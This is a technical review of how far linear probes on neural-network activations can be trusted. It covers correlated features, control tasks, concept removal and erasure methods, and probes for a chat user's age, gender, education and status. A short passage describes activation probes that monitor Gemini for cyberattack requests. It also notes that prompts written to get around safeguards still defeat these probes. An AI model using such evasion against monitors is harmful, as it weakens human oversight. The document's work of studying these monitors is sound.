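# How reliable are probes that read attributes and biases from a model's internal activations?

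## What a probe is and what its accuracy does and does not show

A probe is a small classifier that takes a larger neural network's internal activations as input and predicts some property of what the network is processing. Training the probe does not change the larger network. Researchers have built probes for the part of speech of a word, the truth of a statement, the age of a person chatting with a language model, and the gender of a person in a picture that an image generator has not finished. Some researchers now use probes to take measurements, such as how often an image generator draws engineers as men, so any errors in the probe affect those measurements.

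Activations are the lists of numbers that a neural network's layers produce as they process an input. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer then produces one list per token. In the standard version of BERT, an older language model used in much early probing work, each list has 768 entries. A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains, producing new activations at every step. People can usually learn nothing by looking at such a list, but researchers who use probes hope that a simple rule applied to the whole list can still pick out a property.

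### Training and scoring a linear probe

A researcher runs thousands of sentences or prompts through the model and saves the activations from one layer. A middle layer is a common choice, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used one in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The researcher then labels each saved list of numbers according to the attribute the probe should detect, for example 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds a weight for each position in the list so that the weighted sum is high for examples labelled 1 and low for examples labelled 0. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on held-out examples, which come from the same collection but were not used in the fitting.

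The result is a linear probe:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ the weights, b a constant, z the score and p the estimated probability that the label is 1. For example, a probe that reads three activations might have weights of 2, −0.5 and 1, with b = −1. An input with activations 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5 then gets a score of 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.85 that the person is a woman. Activations of −0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a score of −1.2 and a probability of 0.23. For a text of many tokens, the simplest method is to score every token and average the scores. Nonlinear probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns but makes the results harder to interpret.

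Suppose the test set holds four pictures: two women, with scores of 1.7 and 0.2, and two men, with scores of 0.6 and −1.2. If the probe labels every score above zero as a woman, it gets three of the four right, an accuracy of 75%. Class accuracy is the share of one group's members that a classifier labels correctly, here 100% for women and 50% for men. AUC is the chance that a random positive example (here, a woman) scores above a random negative one (a man). The woman scores higher in three of the four woman–man pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the cut-off.

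A bias rate is the measured share of a model's outputs that show a given attribute value. If two of four people are women but a probe labels three as women, it would report a rate of three quarters instead of half. Knowing the probe's accuracy on each class makes it possible to correct this error. Real bias rates can be extreme. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025), the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced only male faces from a prompt for a serious engineer in glasses, absorbed in a design problem. A prompt for a doctor with compassionate eyes and a warm smile produced 85% women.

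### Why people use probes

The most obvious reason to use probes is their low cost. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only a weighted sum or a calculation not much larger. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes performed about as well as large language models did on the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work contributed to the probes Google now runs on live Gemini traffic. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes matched or beat monitors built on language models of around a billion parameters, with orders of magnitude less computation.

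*Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes inside live services, points out that a probe can also flag a reply before the model has produced the problematic part, because activations exist while the model is still processing its input. A filter that reads finished text can flag the reply only after it has been written.

The older motive for probing is curiosity about what networks learn. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method (Belinkov, 2021), traces this motive to studies from 2015 onwards, in which researchers wanted to interpret representations that nobody could read directly. They reasoned that if a simple classifier can recover, for instance, a verb's tense from a network's activations, the network must have learned something about tense, and most of the problems with probes start from that inference.

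### Four claims behind one accuracy figure

Suppose a gender probe is right on 95% of held-out examples. People take a figure like that as support for at least four claims:

- Information about gender is present in the activations.
- The probe reads gender, and not a correlated feature: a property that tends to occur with gender in the training data, such as an occupation.
- The model uses the information when it produces its output.
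- The probe will work on other inputs.

The claim that information is present in the activations is the weakest and the easiest to support, but even here a probe's accuracy needs a comparison. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe on BERT to recognise names of people, places and the like. It reached 93.5% accuracy, but always giving the most common label would have scored 86.1%. Belinkov adds that probes recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. Text inputs can also contain the attribute directly. If a sentence includes the word "she", we would expect the activations to retain gender. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score therefore has no fixed meaning without the score of a text-only baseline, a classifier that sees only the words, on the same task. A low score doesn't prove absence either, since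 the activations may hold the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

High accuracy shows that an attribute can be predicted from the activations, but not which features the probe uses to predict it. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of engineers and nurses, and 90% of the engineers are men and 90% of the nurses are women. A probe that reads only occupation will score 90% for gender on held-out examples from that set, but 50% on a test set where half the people in each occupation are men and half are women. The 90% score alone does not reveal this problem. In a real case, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a toxicity probe's confidence largely to a handful of features from the model's earliest layers that respond to derogatory words. Those features may be good enough for detecting crude abuse, but politely worded hostility would be a harder test. The same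 analysis found no such short list of word features behind probes for sentiment and reasoning, so word-spotting does not explain every probe. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can put weight on correlated features even when the attribute's own features would give perfect accuracy.

A probe can recover a property that the model does not need for its task, so high accuracy does not show that the model uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one group of networks on ordinary sentence pairs and another on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes recovered tense almost equally well from both groups, with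 accuracies of 82.9% and 82.8% for one type of network, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word representations the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random representations instead, accuracy for that type of network, trained on ordinary pairs, fell to 61.4%.

Accuracy on held-out examples cannot show whether a probe works on other kinds of input, because those examples share the training set's source and its quirks. Testing this requires unseen data, meaning examples from a different source, task or kind of prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that existing types of probe, trained on short prompts, did badly on long ones. Redesigned probes handled long prompts, but prompts written to get around the model's safeguards remained a problem. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) describe an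 auditor whose gender probe separates "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor" with an AUC of 1.0. The AUC drops to 0.70 on a realistic collection in which about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute.

How much each claim matters depends on what the probe is for. A monitor for dangerous requests has to work on prompts its builders never saw, but it can do its job whether or not the model itself uses the information. Someone counting men and women in generated pictures can also ignore whether the model uses the information, but has to rule out correlated features, because a probe that read occupation would report the gender stereotypically associated with the job instead of the one in the picture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, accepts probes for detecting encoded information and for a first look before further analysis, but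 not as the only evidence that a model uses what they find.

### Where the labels come from

Correlated features mostly get in through the labels, and each common source of labels lets in its own kind.

Human annotators supplied the labels for the early work on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Even with careful labels like these, a probe can do well by recognising the word and ignoring its role in the sentence, because many words nearly always take the same tag. With photographs, annotators can only judge appearance, so their labels will correlate with hair and clothing whether or not anyone intended it.

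Labels taken from the prompt need no separate annotation. The researcher writes matched sentences, such as Hai and Li's sentences about two doctors, or asks an image generator for "a photo of a woman", and the wording supplies the label. But this means the label is also in the input. An image generator takes in the prompt at every step of removing noise, so a probe trained on explicit prompts, which state the attribute, may learn the trace that the word "woman" leaves in the activations. Neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a person", matter most for bias audits, and they leave no such trace.

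Labels can also come from another classifier. Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, trained a linear probe on the middle layer of a diffusion model with labels from existing attribute classifiers. This avoids the problem of the word in the prompt, without a human having to look at each picture. But the probe also learns the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier uses short hair as a sign that someone is a man, the probe will learn to do the same, and checking it against that classifier will not reveal the error.

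To study probes for chat users' attributes, researchers have used conversations in which a language model plays a user who is, for example, elderly or has little schooling. Garg objects that these conversations are written to reveal the attribute. The model will include cues that fit the role, and a probe can score very well by detecting them. A high score therefore doesn't show that the probe would work on someone who is just asking for help with a spreadsheet.

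### Control tasks and selectivity

By 2019, users of probes had realised that a probe might be learning the task itself, using the activations only to identify each word. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising the tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

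On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe for part of speech reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the nonlinear one could also memorise most of the random tags, which is a good part of the case for linear probes. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on the real tags was still 97.2% and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

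*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task itself, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the task. It argues that the ideal solver therefore only memorises, and that the task looks little like language. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that how to extend them to whole sentences is less clear. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses an adapted control for probes that predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched in elsewhere. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher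 than the control's by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they read something beyond position.

Selectivity guards against memorisation but not against a correlated feature, unless someone has named that feature and built the control around it, as in the 2026 work on reasoning steps. Random labels break the link to every feature at once, so a gender probe that really reads occupation would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, making it highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question.

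### Removing information to see whether behaviour changes

Elazar and colleagues went after the question of use. If a model relies on a property, they reasoned, then deleting that property from its activations should damage its output. To delete it, they trained a linear probe and subtracted from each list of activations the part that lies along the probe's weights:

h′ = h − ((h·w) / (w·w)) w

In the small example above, the activations 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5 become roughly −0.23, −0.94 and −0.01, and their weighted sum falls from 2.7 to zero. The sum becomes zero for every other input too, so this probe can no longer tell inputs apart. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the procedure until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Because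 removing any direction does some harm, they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
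| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Part of speech clearly passes the test, since removing it did far more damage than random deletion. The start and end of a phrase fail, because BERT predicted words slightly better without them, even though probes read both with over 80% accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six points are few for a correlation. The figures for grammatical relations are weaker evidence than they seem, because deleting 738 of 768 directions at random did nearly as much damage. The result for phrases is also less clear when BERT has to guess a hidden word from its context, where removing the end of a phrase lowered accuracy by 1.5 points,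 compared with 0.4 for random directions.

Interventions have also supported probes, in at least one case by showing that the probe had found something the model used. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement.

A removal test can mislead whether or not the model's behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that unchanged behaviour does not prove the model ignored the property, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the same output by another route. If performance drops, the cause may be the loss of other features, since the deletion follows the probe's weights and also removes correlated features if the probe relies on them. Kumar and colleagues showed that the procedure can even damage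 a model that never used the property.

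## Probes trained on one concept pick up another that goes with it

A probe will use a correlated feature if that makes it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can do so even when the attribute's own features already allow 100% accuracy.

### The margin argument

The proof concerns a linear probe for one attribute, say gender, trained on the activations of a model that does another task, say recognising occupations. To make the probe's task as easy as they could, Kumar and colleagues assumed that some dimensions of the activations respond only to gender and the rest only to occupation, and that a weighted sum of the gender dimensions alone separates every woman in the training data from every man. They also assumed that the model stays fixed and the activations centre on zero.

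Many sets of weights may separate the two groups, and the fitting method determines which set the probe uses. Kumar and colleagues studied the maximum-margin probe. Its boundary, where the score is zero, is as far as possible from the nearest training example, and this distance is called the margin. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if the training data are separable and the fitting runs for long enough.

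An example with two features per person shows the problem. The gender feature c is positive for women and negative for men, and the occupation feature s is positive for nurses and negative for engineers. Most people in the training data are female nurses at (1, 1) or male engineers at (−1, −1). A few are female engineers at (3, −1) or male nurses at (−3, 1). The sign of c gives everyone's gender correctly, so a clean probe would put all its weight on c. The table shows how far the training points lie from the boundary as the weights tilt from c towards s.

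| Tilt towards s | Distance of common points | Distance of rare points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (clean probe) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 10° | 1.16 | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| 30° | 1.37 | 2.10 | 1.37 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 60° | 1.37 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The margin is largest at 45°, where both features count equally. The weights are (0.5, 0.5) when scaled so that the nearest points score 1 or −1. This probe labels all the training data correctly. But a new female engineer at (0.8, −1), whose activations encode her gender slightly more weakly, scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the probe labels her a man.

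The general proof uses the same tilt. Turning the weights by a small angle θ multiplies the gender feature's contribution by cos θ, which reduces it by a fraction of roughly θ²/2, and adds a contribution from occupation proportional to θ. For small angles, the gain exceeds the loss if occupation moves the examples nearest the boundary farther onto their correct side. Examples farther away can lose some distance without becoming the nearest. It is therefore sufficient for the correlated feature to separate women from men among the examples nearest the clean probe's boundary, even if it doesn't separate the others. Kumar and colleagues showed that this condition is also necessary when the attribute takes up only one position, as in the example.

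The proof guarantees only that the weight on occupation isn't zero. The weight could be tiny, so we need experiments to measure how much harm it does.

### Detecting and removing an attribute in text

Kumar and colleagues dropped the simplifying assumptions for their experiments, which used three collections of real text and one artificial one.

| Data | Main task | Attribute that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
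| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, inferred from wording and location |
| Synthetic-Text | Does a text contain number words? | Length of the text |

They sampled 10,000 examples from each real collection and trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on the main task. They varied the correlation between the two labels by changing the share of examples in which the labels agree. This share, κ, ranges from 0.5 (no correlation) to 1 (the labels always agree). In MultiNLI the labels agree when a contradiction contains a negation word, or when a pair that isn't a contradiction contains none.

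The detection test used a model trained only on sentence pairs without negation words, so it had no reason to represent negation. At κ = 0.5, a negation probe was right about 50% of the time, correctly suggesting that the activations didn't encode negation. The probe's accuracy rose with κ, because a probe that only reads whether the sentences contradict each other gets the negation label right in a share κ of cases. In another test, the activations did contain the attribute, and the probe's accuracy was about 94.5% at κ = 0.5. It also rose with κ, but the extra accuracy came from the main task's features.

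They removed the attribute with the procedure from Elazar and colleagues' work on BERT, which trains a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats. The models did not use the attribute, so a correct removal should have changed nothing. On MultiNLI, accuracy on the main task fell to chance at every κ they tried above 0.5. On the two Twitter collections, it fell below 60%. On the artificial text, it reached chance even at κ = 0.5, though more slowly than at higher κ.

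In the two-number example, deleting the direction (0.5, 0.5) moves the female nurses at (1, 1) and the male engineers at (−1, −1) to the same point, (0, 0), so a classifier can no longer tell their occupations apart. The deletion also moves a new female nurse from (3, 1) to (1, −1). A classifier that reads only s, and so ignored gender before the deletion, would now call her an engineer because her gender feature was strong.

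Stopping the deletions as soon as accuracy on the main task drops can be too late. In the artificial text at κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped after six or seven deletions. By then, changing a text's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, although it had not relied on length before. Retraining the classifier after every deletion reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% at correlations above 0.8.

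Adversarial removal, which trains the model to do its main task while making a probe fail, had similar problems. It reduced the model's use of negation on MultiNLI without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on the Twitter collections.

### A score for reliance on the wrong feature

To measure the problem, Kumar and colleagues proposed a spuriousness score. For a gender probe, it uses only the people for whom the usual link between gender and occupation fails, here the female engineers and male nurses:

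spuriousness = |1 − A / A\*|

A is the probe's accuracy on these people, and A\* is the accuracy of a clean probe on the same people. The clean probe is trained on a single occupation, so it cannot learn to use occupation as a cue. If the clean probe gets 80% of these people right, a probe that gets 60% right scores 0.25. A probe that reads only occupation gets all of them wrong and scores 1, however high its overall accuracy.

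In the artificial text, researchers can measure reliance directly by changing the length and seeing how the prediction changes. Across different levels of κ, the score for main-task classifiers correlated with this direct measure at 0.83 when 10% of the labels were wrong and at 0.95 when 30% were. These results are encouraging, but the score needs labels for the correlated feature, so it can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. It also requires a good clean probe. If a single occupation has too few examples to train one, A\* will be low and a bad probe will look acceptable.

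### What this means for gender probes

A gender probe that relies on occupation makes mistakes mainly on female engineers and male nurses, whom a bias audit needs to count. In the worked example, the probe classifies them correctly when their gender is strongly marked but not when it is weakly marked, so testing only on obvious cases would miss the problem. Deleting the probe's direction to make a model fairer could damage the model's knowledge of occupations.

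Kumar and colleagues tested only fairly small language models, but there is evidence of the same problem in image recognition. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts, such as dogs and cars, on an image-recognition network. For each concept, they collected 50 pictures that the probe had wrongly identified as containing it, then trained a second probe with those pictures as its positive examples. Although none of these examples contained the concept, the second probe detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two probes' weights also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions). Probes for sinks and toilets, which share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44.

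Some of this overlap follows from the design, since the first probe selected the second one's training pictures. But 74% is still high for a probe trained without the concept. The experiment also makes the margin argument look less artificial, because with only 100 training pictures and many activations, unregularised logistic regression separated the training data perfectly for every concept.

In language models, *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared two signs of a writer's gender, wording and name. Each of 1,034 prompts was written in a wording associated with women and a wording associated with men, and signed with a man's or a woman's name. Probes identified the wording with 98.8% accuracy but the gender of the name with only 71.7%. Averaging the activations over the whole prompt may have diluted the name, which takes up only a word or two. But if a probe were trained to detect gender from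 ordinary messages, in which wording and names tend to go together, wording would be much easier for it to use. The probes for wording stayed above 97.5% accuracy when the names were all women's or all men's, so it is possible to train a probe that does not depend on the name.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying and deception, and finds that they differ most in the make-up of their training data. One of them, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, was trained on a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with yes and once with no, so its training data can't separate honesty from the word "yes".

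### Balanced and counterfactual training data

The natural remedy is to train the probe on equal numbers of men and women among both engineers and nurses. Kumar and colleagues' results give this some support. With balanced data (κ = 0.5), the probe on MultiNLI did not detect an absent attribute, and removing a concept did not reduce the model to guessing.

However, balancing the data does not change the maximum-margin probe in the worked example, because the margin depends on where the nearest points lie, not on how many people are at each point. With equal numbers at all four points, the weights are still (0.5, 0.5), and the probe still labels the woman at (0.8, −1) a man. Balance helps in practice partly because many probes stop training before they reach the maximum-margin solution. If logistic regression starts from zero weights, its first step follows the difference between the average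 woman and the average man, which in the balanced example lies entirely along c. The weights drift towards s only with longer fitting.

Kumar and colleagues suggest fixing this with counterfactual data, made of pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and are otherwise the same. In the example, adding a female engineer at (1, −1) and a male nurse at (−1, 1) gives the common points counterparts with the same gender feature and the opposite occupation. Occupation then no longer separates women from men near the boundary, and the maximum-margin weights become (1, 0), so the probe uses only the gender feature.

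Such pairs are harder to make for real inputs. "She is an engineer" and "he is an engineer" break the link between gender and occupation, but the probe may just learn to detect the pronoun. Kumar and colleagues add that the result depends on how varied the pairs are and whether they cover every aspect of the feature. Balancing has a similar weakness, because it only works for correlated features that somebody has labelled.

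If the training data contain no exceptions, they cannot be balanced. Researchers have studied this case by training a profession classifier on only the male professors and female nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) broke the model's activations down into interpretable features. Some of the features the classifier used responded to medical or academic terms, while others detected "he" or female names. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers picked out the gender-related features by hand and set them to zero. The resulting classifiers were about as accurate on profession as those from the earlier method, and a measure of leftover gender information stayed near its 50% target. One could remove occupation features from a gender probe in the same way, but someone would have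 to inspect the features and judge them correctly.

### Other ways of fitting the probe

If the maximum-margin objective causes the trouble, using the difference between the two groups' average activations as the weights might avoid it. In the example, this gives a clean probe when there are equal numbers of people at each point. But when 90% of people are at the common points, the weights are proportional to (1.2, 0.8). The woman at (0.8, −1) now gets the right label, but one at (0.6, −1) does not. This method therefore also needs balanced data, though it benefits fully from them, unlike the maximum-margin probe.

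Another option is to add a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, in the hope that only the right feature keeps a nonzero weight. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites an older statistical result that such penalties make an arbitrary selection from each group of correlated features. The selection is also arbitrary in the worked example, because the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for the clean probe (1, 0), for (0.5, 0.5), and for every mixture of the two.

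Holstege, Wouters and colleagues had more success by changing the activations before fitting the probe (*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, 2026). The maximum-margin method keeps the weights small, and a feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to have a large effect on the score. The probe therefore relies more on high-variance features, which are often the misleading ones. Whitening rescales the activations so that all directions have the same variance, and it needs no labels for the correlated feature.

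They measured accuracy on the combination of label and correlated feature where the probe did worst. Whitening raised this accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the type of bird correlates with the background. It also helped on CelebA, where hair colour correlates with gender, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it helped even a probe that already used group-balanced data, so balancing had not fully solved the problem there.

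Whitening relies on the misleading feature being the one with high variance, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that this may not be true of negation words. Whitening also does not help in the worked example. Fitting a maximum-margin probe to whitened data means minimizing the squared scores while keeping every training point's score at least 1 on its correct side. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) already give every point a score of exactly 1, so whitening does not change them.

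### Newer methods of erasing a concept

Repeated deletion, the removal procedure that Kumar and colleagues criticised, now has better alternatives. Mean projection deletes the difference between the group averages in a single step. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) prevents any linear probe from recovering the attribute while changing the activations as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that both methods removed the target property more effectively than repeated deletion and distorted the remaining information less. So some of the damage in the older experiments came from the procedure.

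But neither method can distinguish gender from a feature correlated with it. If 90% of people are at the common points in the worked example, mean projection shrinks a female nurse's occupation feature from 1 to about 0.23. If each point had the same number of people, it would delete only c and leave occupation unchanged.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced SPLICE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Like LEACE, SPLICE removes all linear information about an attribute, but it also preserves the covariance between the activations and a label that the user wants to keep. They compared it with LEACE and with SAL, an earlier erasure method, on three Llama language models. They aimed to remove stereotypes about occupations, such as the assumption that plumbers are men, and keep factual information about gender, such as the difference between a waiter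 and a waitress.

All three methods nearly eliminated the influence of stereotypes. Before removal, each additional unit on a stereotype scale multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6 to 4.0. Afterwards, the factor was between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 means no influence. The table gives the same factor for factual gender, which the methods should not have changed.

| Model | Before removal | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
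|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE preserved the factual influence better than the others but still changed it substantially, raising it by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and lowering it by nearly a third in Llama 3. It also sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, where many researchers place their probes. Holstege and colleagues proved that an unregularised linear classifier makes the same predictions whether it is retrained after SPLICE, LEACE or SAL. All three methods delete the same part of the activations and differ only in how they rearrange the rest.

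Some limits on concept erasure apply to every method. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the most information that can remain after a concept is completely erased. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves that no method can make an image generator completely forget one of two entangled concepts without affecting the other. The minimum damage to the other concept grows as the erasure becomes more thorough, and results from thirteen existing methods were consistent with this trade-off.

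## Probes for the age, gender, education and status of a chat user

Teenagers and pensioners tend to ask about different things in different words, so a probe for a chat user's age could be detecting topic or wording instead. Researchers have nevertheless used such probes to argue that a chat model holds a user model, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines as everything the model infers about the person it is talking to. Viégas and Wattenberg suggested in 2023 that chatbots should display their user models on a dashboard. A year later, a group that included both of them published evidence that these user models exist.

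### The dashboard study

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They found no real conversations labeled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations, playing both the assistant and a user from a given group. The instructions asked for conversations that reflected the user's attribute, and some of the instructions for education suggested that the user might mention a diploma.

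GPT-4 then classified the users based on the finished conversations. Its labels matched the assigned ones 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for status. It could not classify education conclusively unless the user stated it.

Chen and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence about the attribute, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of the conversation and took the activations at that sentence's last word. For the control probes, they took the activations at the last token of the user's final message, just before the model replies.

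They also used the probes for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it generates text:

h′ = h + N v

Here v is the direction given by a probe's weights, and N sets the strength. Chen and colleagues steered ten layers at once, with N = 8 for the control probes and a shift of the same size for the reading probes. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards opposite groups, and GPT-4 had to match the two answers to the two groups, which it would get right about half the time by guessing.

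| Attribute | Groups | Accuracy, reading probe | Accuracy, control probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | Male, female | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college or more | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Status | Lower, middle, upper | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

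The model first offered both direct and connecting flights from Los Angeles to Hawaii, but after steering towards low status it answered that there were no direct flights. For the formal event, it suggested a fade haircut to a "male" user and a French twist to a "female" one.

Probing worked much better than asking the model about the user. When Chen and colleagues asked for the user's gender, the model refused to guess in 88% of conversations. In one example, the middle layers already indicated the right answer, but the last two layers replaced it with a noncommittal one. So a probe can find information that safety training keeps out of the model's replies.

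Chen and colleagues also took the general rise in accuracy from early to late layers as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. This argument is weak because the reading probes always take their input from the same word, "is", and before the first layer the numbers for that word are identical in every conversation. Accuracy therefore has to start at chance and rise as the layers bring in information from earlier in the text, whether or not that information goes beyond the raw text.

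Two further tests used text by real people. Chen and colleagues gave the model five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. Without retraining, the reading probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of the two class accuracies) of 85%, and the control probe 70%. This is probably the best evidence in the study that a probe learned more than how two role-playing models write.

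The other test, in which 19 people used the dashboard, is weak evidence that the probes are accurate. After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A dashboard that showed "adult, college, female" to everybody would have averaged at least 82%, because every participant had at least a college degree, 17 of the 19 were under 35, and 11 were women. The sessions were more informative about how the readings relate to the model's behaviour. One man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed him as a woman. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which a wrong reading matched the way the model was treating the user, as one would expect if the probe were correctly reading a wrong guess by the model.

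### A classifier that sees only the words

In October 2026, Garg re-examined the dashboard probes by testing how well a classifier could predict a user's group from the text alone, without a language model. This baseline counted single words, pairs of neighbouring words and runs of two to four characters, gave common ones less weight, and learned from the same role-played conversations which counts went with which group. Garg tried linear and nonlinear classifiers, and the linear one did best every time.

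To compare the baseline with a probe, Garg proposes a score based on headroom, the gap between the baseline and the best accuracy that anyone could achieve from the full input:

headroom score = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the baseline that uses only the words, and 1 means it recovers everything that baseline missed. Nobody knows the highest possible accuracy for these conversations, so Garg set it to 1 (100%), which can only lower a positive score. For gender, the rounded accuracies give (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, and Garg's unrounded ones give 0.27.

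| Attribute | Text-only baseline (95% interval) | Baseline, user's turns only | Reading probe | Headroom score, reading probe | Headroom score, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% (97–99) | 98% | 98% | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 92% (89–94) | 91% | 94% | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Education | 97% (96–98) | 98% | 96% | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| Status | 96% (95–98) | 95% | 97% | 0.14 | −0.43 |

Every reading probe's accuracy falls within the baseline's 95% interval, and every control probe's accuracy falls below the baseline itself. The headroom scores exaggerate these differences because, with a baseline of 98%, one percentage point of accuracy moves the score by about 0.5. Garg therefore relies on the direct comparison with the baseline.

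The baseline does just as well when it sees only the user's messages, so the cues are in what the role-played users write. The oddest result is for education, which GPT-4 often could not tell, while a word counter trained on these conversations was right 97% of the time. The word counter had training examples and GPT-4 did not, but such a large gap suggests that the conversations contain regular patterns that have little to do with how educated people talk.

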